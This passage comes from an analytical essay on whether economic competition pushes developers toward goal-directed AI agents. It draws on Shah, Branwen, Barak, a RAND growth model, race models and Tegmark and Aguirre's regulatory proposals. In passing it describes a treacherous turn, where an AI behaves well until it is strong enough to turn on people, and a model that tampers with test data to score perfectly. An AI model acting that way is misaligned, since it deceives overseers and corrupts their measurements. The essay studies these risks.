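Shah's third essay starts by noting that people are at least partly goal-directed and want AI to help them reach their goals, so it seems natural that they would build AI that pursues goals too. Shah answered that the person and the AI together have to work towards the goal, but the AI alone need not. He conceded that if the AI is much more intelligent than the person, she will probably do best to delegate most or all of the decisions to it, and the AI could then look mostly goal-directed. He hoped that her small remaining role in the decisions, as with his day-long agent, might still be enough to prevent this.

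Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues more bluntly that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. Branwen distinguishes tool AIs, which only compute answers, from agent AIs, which act on their own and learn by reinforcement. Someone who asks for driving directions, for example, would rather be at the destination without having driven there. He expects regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once to slow the spread of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying a book on the dangers of AI, likewise attributes companies' interest in agents to demand from users and excitement among investors.

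However, customers want only some of what a determined agent would do. Someone who orders a parcel wants a courier that finds another road when a bridge is closed, but not one that refuses a change of address. Demand therefore gives developers a reason to build systems that overcome obstacles and no reason to build systems that resist their owners. But developers may not know how to train systems to overcome obstacles without also training them to resist.

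### The person in the loop

Branwen's main economic argument is that whoever checks a tool's output limits the speed of the whole process. He takes this from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: as one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part comes to take most of the time. Let h be the share of the time that the person takes at the start, and k the factor by which everything else speeds up. The process then runs

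S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times as fast as before. In Branwen's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the whole can never run more than twice as fast. If the person accounts for 10 per cent of the delay, the limit is ten times.

| Person's share of the time at the start | Speed when the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed when the rest is 100 times as fast | Limit |
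|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The incentive to remove a person from a process grows as the software doing the rest improves. If the person takes 10 per cent of the time, removing them makes the process only 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as fast. Once the rest runs 100 times as fast, the same person, working as well as before, takes 92 per cent of the total time, and removing them makes the process 12 times as fast.

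This calculation fits work in which every decision must be quick. Where only the number of decisions per day matters, a firm can hire ten checkers, or have one person check every tenth decision, which raises the limit in the 10 per cent case from 10 to 100. Much office work can use this remedy, but trading and air combat can't. Trading with few people involved also carries risks. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 through a fault in its trading software. Branwen finds this unsurprising, since a firm can't keep many people in its trading loops and stay profitable, and the few it has may not find the problem in time.

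Militaries have other reasons to remove the operator. A remotely piloted drone needs a constant communications link, which an enemy can jam, and a submarine that must keep silent can't have a remote operator. The US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones.

Keeping a person involved sometimes makes the result worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program did most of the play and the humans chose among its suggestions. According to Branwen, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people now mostly prepare openings. But chess suits this argument unusually well because its rules define winning. In most work, the person is also the one who knows what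 result is wanted, and a faster program doesn't replace that knowledge.

### Doing better than people

Shah's second argument for goal-directed AI is that it can find solutions nobody had thought of. His example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder. Pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for a machine to outperform humans. Shah called this a good argument but thought the problems with goal-directed agents made it worth looking for other ways to do so, such as extended imitation of human reasoning or systems that stay uncertain about the goal.

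AlphaGo's training gives the argument some support. As Branwen describes it, the network first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it a tool in his sense and brought it to professional level. It then surpassed every human player by playing against itself and learning from who won, partly because self-play reached positions that never appeared in the human games.

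But the finished player may not have to be goal-directed. When a reader asked whether AlphaGo was goal-directed, Shah said it was, because it searches through possible continuations before it moves. He said the trained network alone would not be, although it would still beat the reader at Go. So training to win can produce a strong player that only turns each position into a move, as the noughts-and-crosses table does, and that would probably cope as badly with a change of rules.

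Branwen thinks that making choices helps a system at every stage of learning, not only in games. A network can choose which parts of its input need the most computation, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take roughly a thousand attempts. A program that always tests the midpoint of the remaining range needs ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A robot arm learning to grip is a harder case, because a large set of random movements will probably contain no successful grip. The arm has to try its best guess, learn from the result and try again.

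Most of these choices have little to do with the drives Omohundro described. The temperature program chooses its own experiments, but it stops after ten tests and would gain nothing by staying on. Ordinary code can make such choices, as LawZero's Scaffold does. Branwen's idea of an action covers everything from a neural network attending to parts of its input to the behavior of an armed drone, so the success of attention is not evidence that long-term goals are valuable.

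YouTube's recommendations come closer to the case that worries people. The company had used a system that predicted the next video a user would watch. It replaced this with one that learned by reinforcement from the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called the change the largest single launch improvement in two years and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". The improvement came from the kind of feedback that LawZero excludes.

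Branwen suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, is a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Drivers follow its routes and so change the traffic, Google collects data on that traffic, and it presumably adjusts the product to increase its use. He infers this from how Google usually works, without evidence about how it trains Maps.

### Whether an agent can always match a tool

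Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, which makes it a tool, so it does as well as a tool where acting doesn't help and better where acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon distant enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses.

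Those conditions can fail in ordinary circumstances. Suppose a clinic is choosing between a program that answers patients' questions and one that can also move their appointments. The second program makes 50 bad changes, costing £20 each, before it learns when to leave appointments alone. If it then earns the clinic an extra £5 a day, it takes 200 days to recover the £1,000, so a clinic that replaces its software every six months should buy the first program.

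The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas a developer has a fixed budget and gets whatever system training produces. Branwen acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train, but he expects them to outperform tools as hardware and data grow. The proof also covers only performance, and an agent's option to do nothing doesn't help a customer whose records it has deleted.

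An agent that decides for itself which experiments are worth running has to give weight to results far in the future. Safer designs such as MONA and Shah's day-long agent remove that long horizon.

### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak questioned whether acting is what makes these systems intelligent. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares intelligence with physical strength. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, and Barak can't, but Barak and a forklift together are stronger than she is. He regards a large language model as a forklift for thinking. It is trained to continue text, and a person or an AI agent built on top of it can use its ability.

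His argument rests on how developers use their computing power. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text, and the rest into adapting the predictor to its job. A model can take trillions of training steps on stored text, but not by acting and waiting for a reward each time. At one second per reward, 3.6 trillion consecutive steps would take about 114,000 years. Simulators and many copies running in parallel would shorten that considerably, so the argument is strongest where feedback comes only from the real world.

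Barak expected developers to build agents, and he didn't claim that tools alone could provide the same economic benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagreed with him in the comments, accepted that training on prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency. But he pointed out that people can very easily turn such a system into an agent, and that competition gives them a reason to. Neither disputed the other's main facts, but they disagreed about what follows from them. Barak thought if many agents draw on the same predictor, a world of competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single system, though not necessarily safer.

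If Barak is right about how these models learned, premise 3 is weaker than Branwen makes it, at least for the language models of 2023, because most of their ability came from passive data. This is less reassuring about safety, because a small amount of further training, or even a written instruction, can direct all of a model's ability toward a goal.

### From acting to pursuing a goal

Shah's third argument concerns reinforcement learning, which he thought the most likely route to AI that exceeds human performance. Its stated aim is to produce a goal-directed agent, since its mathematics describes an agent that maximises its reward for the rest of time. Shah answered that the agents that existed then did not behave this way. They repeated behaviour that had worked before and usually failed in situations unlike their training. He therefore saw no reason to expect a *treacherous turn*, in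 which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people, because these agents would never have turned on people before.

He also doubted that the method would extend to long tasks, such as a chief executive's job. A developer would have to write a reward for running a company well, then let the system learn by trying many ways of doing it. If each attempt lasted a year and training needed 10,000 attempts, that would take 10,000 company-years of experience. The system could perhaps learn from shorter stretches of the job, but Shah doubted that this would generalise to the whole. He concluded that an AI chief executive would probably come from something other than ordinary reinforcement learning, and might not be goal-directed. He was not predicting that this would take long.

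A reader asked why researchers hadn't trained agents to search for the best action, which ought to generalise better. Shah replied that they had tried, and that with plenty of data, agents that planned with a learned model of the world did worse than agents that didn't. He guessed that such a model is reliable only for situations like those in its training data, so a search through it finds either a familiar plan or a nonsensical one that the model wrongly rates highly.

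These replies depend on the methods of 2019, so they are much weaker than his argument that intelligence doesn't logically imply goals. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the opposing case that longer tasks require more initiative. That is plausible for a chief executive, who meets problems nobody listed in advance. But a system that takes initiative on an employer's behalf, and stops when the employer says so, would meet this need as well as one with a lasting goal of its own. Premise 4 therefore supports goal-directed behaviour on long tasks much better than it supports the drives that make such behaviour dangerous.

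The fourth argument in Shah's essay is that the generally intelligent beings we know of, humans and perhaps some animals, all seem to have goals. Shah gave this little weight because it may be only a correlation in a sample of one. Octopuses, whose nervous systems evolved very differently from ours, enlarge the sample somewhat. But evolution produced all of these creatures by searching blindly through a vast number of designs, and AI developers can work differently. The argument made Shah warier of building AI by that kind of search, but it did not persuade him that every good AI system must have goals.

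### Goals that people could check

Some people want goal-directed AI because a goal makes a system predictable. Someone playing Magnus Carlsen at chess can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. This is the fifth argument Shah considered, and he found it puzzling, because if a goal-directed system tends towards catastrophe, being able to predict the catastrophe is a poor reason to build one. He also expected, as in his first essay, that people would predict any real system better from knowing how it works than from its goal.

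Wei Dai's additions to Shah's list make a better case for a known goal. All three come from a comment under the essay, and they concern people's trust in one another as much as their trust in machines:

- **Value drift.** An AI with a fixed goal is a defence against the corruption and manipulation that Dai feared. Shah asked whether this meant locking today's values in for good. Dai thought not, since the goal could in principle refer to the judgement of idealised people, although he doubted that the known proposal for this was feasible.
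- **Cooperation.** Several parties could build one agent and verify that its goal combines their interests. Two shipping firms, for example, might merge their fleets under a program that maximises the sum of their profits, where neither would accept a program that obeys the other firm's manager.
- **Trust.** People may trust an AI with explicit goals that they can check more than one that a distant stranger controls. Shah suggested that making AI easier to understand would do as much. Dai replied that the stranger was the larger problem, because understanding a person better might only show us why we shouldn't trust them.

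The shipping firms show why these reasons matter commercially and militarily. If verified agents let rivals pool their resources, groups that refuse to use them will be at a disadvantage. But the firms have to be able to read an agent's goal, which they could do with a minimax program but not with a large neural network. Until someone solves that problem, Dai's second and third reasons apply to agents that developers don't know how to build, and the first requires getting the goal right from the start.

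A reviewer of Shah's essays added that powerful goal-directed agents seem necessary, or at least very desirable, for defending people against other AI systems that have gone wrong. Shah replied that he certainly did not now believe people should dispense with goal-directedness altogether, and that he might once have believed it but didn't think he had.

### An estimate of the difference

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tried to put a number on what agents are worth. The report compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In both, output is

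Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65,

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is labour. In "Tool World", L counts only people. In "Agent World", L also includes AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. Their number depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought, and it can grow faster still once agents begin to replicate themselves, at some point between 2026 and 2030.

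In the model, technology grows through research. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, each as productive as one to twenty human researchers. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean size in 2045, relative to Tool World |
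|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 points at the median. In about 2 per cent of runs, where agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce, Tool World grew faster by roughly 0.1 points a year.

The report inconsistently describes Agent World's economy as "nearly four times", 3.6 times and three times as large as Tool World's by 2045. The table supports 3.6. "Nearly four" may come from the comparison with an economy without AI, which gives 3.68, and "three" matches neither comparison.

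All of these multiples also overstate the typical run. Twenty years of growth at the mean rates gives a multiple of (1.058/1.020)²⁰ = 2.1, and the median rates give (1.046/1.020)²⁰ = 1.7. The average of 3.55 is much higher because a few runs, in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger, pull it up. The same caution applies to economies in which agents make up at least 90 per cent of researchers. The report gives their growth advantage by 2045 as more than 15, 25 and 30 points in different passages. Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little.

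Sytsma calls the overall result unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as an economy limited by its population. A tool can't double a researcher's output, while the number of agents can grow to billions. The most influential factor was how many agents a given amount of hardware can run, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold for lack of direct evidence. The model also treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes, leaves out transition costs, and assumes that developers have made the agents safe. Studies of existing AI suggest that it complements human work instead. If so, Agent World would probably grow significantly more slowly.

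Sytsma then asked how large the benefits of safety would have to be to justify staying with tools until 2045. They would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on attitudes to risk. Sytsma considers this a low bar if the alternative includes a chance of human extinction. But having agents that can replicate themselves arrive a year earlier was worth about 60 per cent of a year's output at the median, which is a strong incentive to hurry.

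Nothing in these equations represents a goal. An "agent" in the model is anything that can do a worker's job and that people can copy. An assistant that always accepts correction would count, and so would Drexler's bounded services if they ran without human workers. The 3.8 points measure what an economy might gain by no longer depending on human labour, whether or not the systems doing the work have goals of their own.

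## Whether competition leaves developers a choice

If goal-directed agents earn more than the alternatives, a developer can still decline to build them and settle for a smaller income. Competition removes that option only if four further conditions hold:

1. Rivals can build the agent too. A firm that alone knew how could hold back without losing its place.
2. Buyers reward the firm that builds it. If customers avoided agents they thought dangerous, restraint would cost little.
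3. The danger falls partly on others. A firm that would bear the whole cost of an accident has every reason to count it.
4. No rule binds all the rivals. A drug company could sell its products years earlier without clinical trials, but it doesn't fall behind by running them, because regulators require the same of its competitors.

Governments decide whether a rule is binding, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises them for acting as if they did not. According to the institute, the idea that another company will build advanced AI if one doesn't gives the industry "a veneer of inevitability" and governments an excuse to do nothing. The institute adds that the US government under both Biden and Trump used investment, executive power and its own inaction on regulation to push American firms ahead.

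### Danger as a form of inefficiency

In a comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Wei Dai objected that an alternative design has to solve safety and efficiency at the same time. Shah replied that danger makes a system less efficient, since a system that might cause a catastrophe is worth less. He thought people might still build one if they underestimated the chance of catastrophe or were in a race. But he hoped researchers could convince "all the relevant actors" that the chance was significant, in which case the alternatives would not need to be as efficient to compete.

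Shah agreed with Dai that people lack good concepts for thinking about alternatives to goal-directed agents, and called this the alternatives' biggest downside. Without a theory that explains why its design is safer, a developer will find it hard to persuade a rival or a customer to pay for the added safety.

Shah's two reasons call for different remedies. Better information can correct an underestimate, but it may do nothing about a race.

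### Two firms

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms share a market. If both hold back from building goal-directed agents, each earns 50. If only one builds, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. If both build, they split the market again and earn 50 each. But each agent adds a chance p of an accident that costs both firms L, so its expected cost to each of them is pL. One firm's expected result is then:

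| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 50 | 20 − pL |
| **Firm builds** | 80 − pL | 50 − 2pL |

In both columns, the firm gets 30 − pL more by building than by holding back. So whenever pL is below 30, the firm does better by building, whatever the rival does. Suppose p is 1 per cent and L is 1,000, so pL is 10. Building then gives 70 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 30 instead of 10 if the rival builds. Both firms therefore build and get 30 each, although each would have got 50 if both had held back.

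This result depends on the assumption that agents only move customers from one firm to the other. If agents also enlarged the market, so that two builders earned 65 each before accidents, both firms would gain from building as long as pL stayed below 7.5. Whether the firms are in a trap therefore depends partly on the size of the economic advantage.

Shah's remedy works for some values of pL. Suppose the true pL is 40 but both firms believe it is 10. They build, and each can expect to lose 30. If someone convinces them of the true figure, each will stop out of self-interest, without any agreement. But if the true figure is 10, firms that know it will still build, and persuading them to stop would require exaggerating it.

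The table also leaves out everyone except the two firms. An accident might harm the public far more than it harms either company, and the firms' calculation would stay the same.

Liability can add those losses to the builder's costs. Suppose the same accident would cost the public 2,000, and the law makes the firm whose agent caused it compensate everyone. The builder's expected cost is then 1 per cent of 4,000 (1,000 for itself, 1,000 for its rival and 2,000 for the public), or 40, so building no longer pays. However, a firm can't lose more than it has. If it goes bankrupt after losing 1,500, its expected cost is only 15 and building pays again. Liability therefore deters firms least from risking the largest accidents, and it can't deter them from risking one that would leave nobody to sue.

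A binding rule can deter firms through penalties even if they don't bear the harm themselves. With pL at 10, building brings an extra 20, so if inspectors would catch a firm half the time, the fine must exceed 40 to deter it. If the rule holds, both firms earn 50 instead of 30. Each firm therefore has a reason to want a rule it would not follow voluntarily, and can sincerely ask for regulation while building what it wants regulated.

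Partial progress in safety research can leave everyone worse off if nothing else restrains the firms. At a pL of 40, both firms hold back and earn 50. If researchers make agents half as dangerous, pL falls to 20, both firms build, and each can expect only 50 − (2 × 20) = 10. This doesn't count against safety research in general, since enough of it would bring pL close to zero.

### The most optimistic firm

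With many firms, the outcome depends on the one that worries least. Suppose the true pL is 40, so that a well-informed firm would hold back. The firms estimate the danger separately, and each has a one in ten chance of putting it below 30 and building. The chance that at least one of n firms builds is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19 per cent for two firms, 65 per cent for ten and over 99 per cent for fifty. The firm most likely to build is the one that most underestimates the danger, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

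It is therefore much harder to convince all the relevant actors, as Shah hopes to, than to convince most of them. Convincing most would still help if each agent adds its own risk, since there would be a tenth as many agents if one firm in ten built them as if all ten did. But the careful firms would lose customers to the firm that builds agents, which could spend the extra revenue on building more. Investors in the careful firms may also replace managers who keep losing customers to a competitor whose product hasn't yet gone wrong.

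### A race to be first

Firms that compete year after year can sometimes hold back without a regulator. In the example with pL at 10, a firm that breaks an informal understanding to hold back gains 20 once. If its rival then builds too, the firm loses 20 in every later round. As long as each round matters at least half as much as the one before, the firm gains nothing overall by breaking the understanding. This works only if each firm can see what the other is building and there are later rounds, which there won't be if the first firm to succeed takes the whole market for good.

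*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of that kind. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

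A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, which can add at most 1 to a team's score.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all the teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But 1/n of the time it would have won anyway, and it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives

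s = μ / (e × n),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team settles on s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
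|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

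Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. A team that knows neither has to choose for the average case. This result counts against trying to calm a race through openness. But the model covers only knowledge of capability, and as they note, secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

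The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and five hostile teams still accept a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Warning them would therefore do no good, but it would help if they minded less about another team winning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups merge, share technology or agree on common aims.

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that the winner takes everything. It also leaves out customers, governments and the public. To apply it to Shah's question, one can treat choosing a slower design without goals of its own as choosing a high safety level. If somebody found such a design that was just as fast, teams would have no reason to abandon it. Dai sets the same condition by demanding that an alternative solve safety and efficiency together.

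### Incentives and the pull of rationality

Competition affects what developers choose to build, but AI might become goal-directed regardless of their choices if more capable systems naturally turn into agents that do whatever best achieves some end. Krueger (2019) named this idea in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* and explained why he doubted it.

Krueger's example is a program trained to predict labels as accurately as possible. It could reach 100 per cent if it altered the test data so that every example belonged to the same class. A program that pursued accuracy by any available means would do this when it had the chance. In his experience as a machine learning researcher, the usual training methods don't seem to produce programs that behave this way. He suspected that a system may need to be quite rational before it will make itself more so, and he thought that from the point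 of view of machine learning, rationality is more or less a design choice. Developers can make a system short-sighted, for instance, or give it a flawed model of its surroundings.

In a reply to Shah under the essay, Krueger wrote that people's incentives to build goal-directed agents are a larger and more important source of risk than any such pull. This agrees with Shah, and it is good news for designers, because a restrained system may stay restrained. It also means that people would have to coordinate to avoid building such agents. Steven Byrnes commented that even if everyone in the discussion agreed never to build them, it would be hard to get everyone on earth to agree forever. Abram Demski added that people could use the methods behind a harmless system to build an agent. If so, the first condition for compulsion, that rivals can build the agent too, is likely to hold eventually.

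Krueger did not dismiss the pull entirely. He recalled a system without a memory that learned to store information in its surroundings, and a commenter remembered a simulated robot that did this through the position of its arms. Krueger concluded that even if all developers try in good faith to build safe systems, they could still fail if they wrongly assume there is no such pull. A rule requiring systems without goals would then need tests of the systems' behavior as well as limits on their design.

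### Whether defence needs agents

Some people think that not building goal-directed agents would be dangerous as well as costly, because somebody will eventually release a hostile agent and only another agent could stop it. One reviewer of Shah's essays thought goal-directed agents were almost necessary for defence, because protecting people would take very sophisticated long-term plans carried out in the physical world. In the reviewer's view, the ability to make such plans is almost the definition of being goal-directed.

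Shah answered that people can vary how much of the planning they leave to the AI. At one extreme, a person gives an instruction every minute, and at the other, a person gives a single instruction that covers everything forever. People can choose a point in between based on how strong the competition is. Better tools can help people give more guidance in less time, and laws can weaken the competition.

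The reviewer doubted that planning divides up like this. They argued that people who follow a plan they can't understand are only an extension of the machine, and that people who do understand it might as well let the machine carry it out. The reviewer also expected hostile agents to have an advantage over a system that imitates human reasoning, because the agents would use their computing power more efficiently and take more risks.

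Someone who reviews a machine's plan can refuse it or change it and still let the machine carry out the rest, so the reviewer has options besides blind obedience and full delegation. Review takes time, and how much that matters depends on the kind of defence. A bank that wants to find and repair weaknesses in its software before an attack can use bounded services and review their work. During an attack that lasts a few seconds, it can't wait for a person. The argument from defence therefore gives good reasons to build systems that act quickly without supervision, but weaker reasons to build systems with lasting goals of their own.

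In another discussion, a commenter guessed that systems without goals of their own could defend people well if they were built first and kept hostile agents from gaining power. Another replied that people are not safe either, because AI that faithfully serves them could change their surroundings so fast that their judgement fails, and developers could then blame the users.

The need for defence also changes the two firms' incentives. Suppose a firm without an agent can't protect itself from a rival's, so its income falls to −10 instead of 20, and suppose pL is 40. If the rival holds back, the firm gets 80 − 40 = 40 by building and 50 by holding back, so it should hold back. If the rival builds, the firm gets 50 − 80 = −30 by building and −10 − 40 = −50 by holding back, so it should build. Each firm now wants to do whatever the other does. An agreement between them needs no fines, because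 neither gains by breaking it, but each must be confident that the other is keeping it.

### Keeping AI to tools by agreement

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, both think governments can change the conditions of the race. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued against a strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described, in which a group of democracies builds powerful AI quickly to gain a lead over its adversaries. Tegmark distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thought the AI race was a suicide race because developers were closer to building AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks than to knowing how to control it.

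In the terms of the two-firm example, Tegmark claims that pL is far above 30 for each side. If he is right, each country should hold back even without a treaty. He proposes that each country first adopt safety standards for its own sake, as it does for drugs and aircraft. The United States and China would then have reason to harmonise their standards and press other countries to follow. The standards would be numerical, like those for jet engines, whose failure rate he puts below 0.0001 per cent per hour. Developers could sell any tool that met the standards. They could not sell a system that nobody knows how to control, which would give them a strong commercial reason to find out how.

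Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is less confident that self-interest is enough. He thinks the forces behind the race make it very difficult for any party to stop alone. Governments would have to restrain companies, and agreements would have to restrain governments. His main target is AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he proposes four measures:

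- Developers report the total computation that goes into training and running their largest models.
- Governments cap that computation, initially at 10²⁷ calculations for any model and 10²⁰ calculations per second while it runs.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties face strict liability, which means they pay for harm whether or not they were careless. They can escape it by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
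- Regulators license systems in tiers, and the most capable need guarantees of safety before anyone develops them.

Each measure removes one of the conditions that would force developers to build agents. The caps and licences apply to all rivals, and liability makes developers responsible for the harm they cause. Aguirre would extend liability to executives personally, and in some cases make it criminal, because he expects companies to regard fines as trivial. This would partly solve the problem of firms that go bankrupt and can't pay for an accident, since their managers could still go to prison.

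He expects the rules to be enforceable because few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. The chips could also help with inspection. A signal can travel no more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Other chips could stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission.

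Tegmark's and Aguirre's ideas of a tool differ from Shah's idea of a system without goals. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, and he includes self-driving cars. Aguirre counts AlphaGo, which Shah called goal-directed, among the least worrying systems because it is narrow and easy to control. A goal-directed system could therefore be legal under either proposal. Both proposals try to exclude uncontrollable systems, which may be the better target because inspectors can measure computation and test for control more easily than they can establish that a system has no goal.

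Aguirre raises some of the objections himself. Making a system much more intelligent or general also tends to make it more capable of acting alone, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. The rules would also have to cover what people add to a tool after its release. He answers "maybe" when he asks whether such powerful tools are manageable.

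The caps would also weaken over the years, and Aguirre regards them as a way to gain time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with the most capable models, the same result would take about 1/98 of the computation after five years. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to lower the cap from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁵, the level at which Aguirre would start to require reports. Cheaper hardware would also let more people afford the necessary computing power.

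Others doubt that countries would agree. One commenter on Tegmark's essay pointed to the poor record of treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate. Another thought the real disagreement was over whether it is more dangerous to lose control of AI or to live permanently under an authoritarian power that built it first. Someone who fears the second more will see a lead as protection and a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call this high enmity, and in their model it adds to the danger. Aguirre concedes that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. As a hopeful example, he notes that militaries have chosen not to build armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could.

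How much people would lose by waiting is also in dispute. Aguirre thinks they would lose "surprisingly little" without fully autonomous general AI and can wait for the rest. Sytsma's model implies that waiting could mean large losses, but it assumes that the agents are safe, and some safe agents might meet Tegmark's standards.

Company leaders have shown little support for binding limits. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) wrote that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies to sign a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be built safely. None signed, although Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed a 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. He also reported that someone at a leading company would have signed but feared for their career.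 Tegmark sees the same division in policy, between those who favour voluntary commitments and those who want legally binding standards.

By September 2026, some people inside the companies were asking for outside help. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This is what the two-firm example suggests a developer would do if it saw the danger but would lose by stopping alone. But a slower race can still produce the same systems. Tegmark and Aguirre instead want governments to forbid some of those systems until somebody can show how to control them.

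## What developers built from 2019 to 2026

In January 2019, Shah forecast that economic efficiency would push developers towards goal-directed agents. Nearly eight years of product launches, sales and test results can show whether developers built systems that act with little supervision, but not whether those systems pursue goals of their own. A warehouse robot, for example, can work all night unsupervised without having its own goals.

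### From text predictors to agents

In February 2019, a month after Shah's last essay, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text. Its successor GPT-3 (2020) could translate or write simple programs if the user's text began with a few examples. These models took in text, continued it and stopped, so they were closer to Karnofsky's tool than to an agent. They were also awkward to use. Someone who typed a question might get back a list of more questions, because many web pages continue that way.

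OpenAI's remedy was to train on human approval. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 77 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model towards answers with high scores. Christiano helped develop this method in 2017, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in early 2022 and for ChatGPT that November. The result resembles Arthur, his approval-directed agent, except that Arthur would compare possible actions by their predicted ratings every time it acted. A chatbot's answers are compared during training, and the finished network writes without using the reward model.

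A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent. The program sends the model a task and a list of commands it may use, such as searching the web or editing a file. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and this repeats until the model writes a final answer. In March 2023 a developer released Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in such a loop, and OpenAI began to let ChatGPT call outside services. Kokotajlo was right that people could easily turn a text predictor into an agent, but Auto-GPT often repeated itself or lost track of its task.

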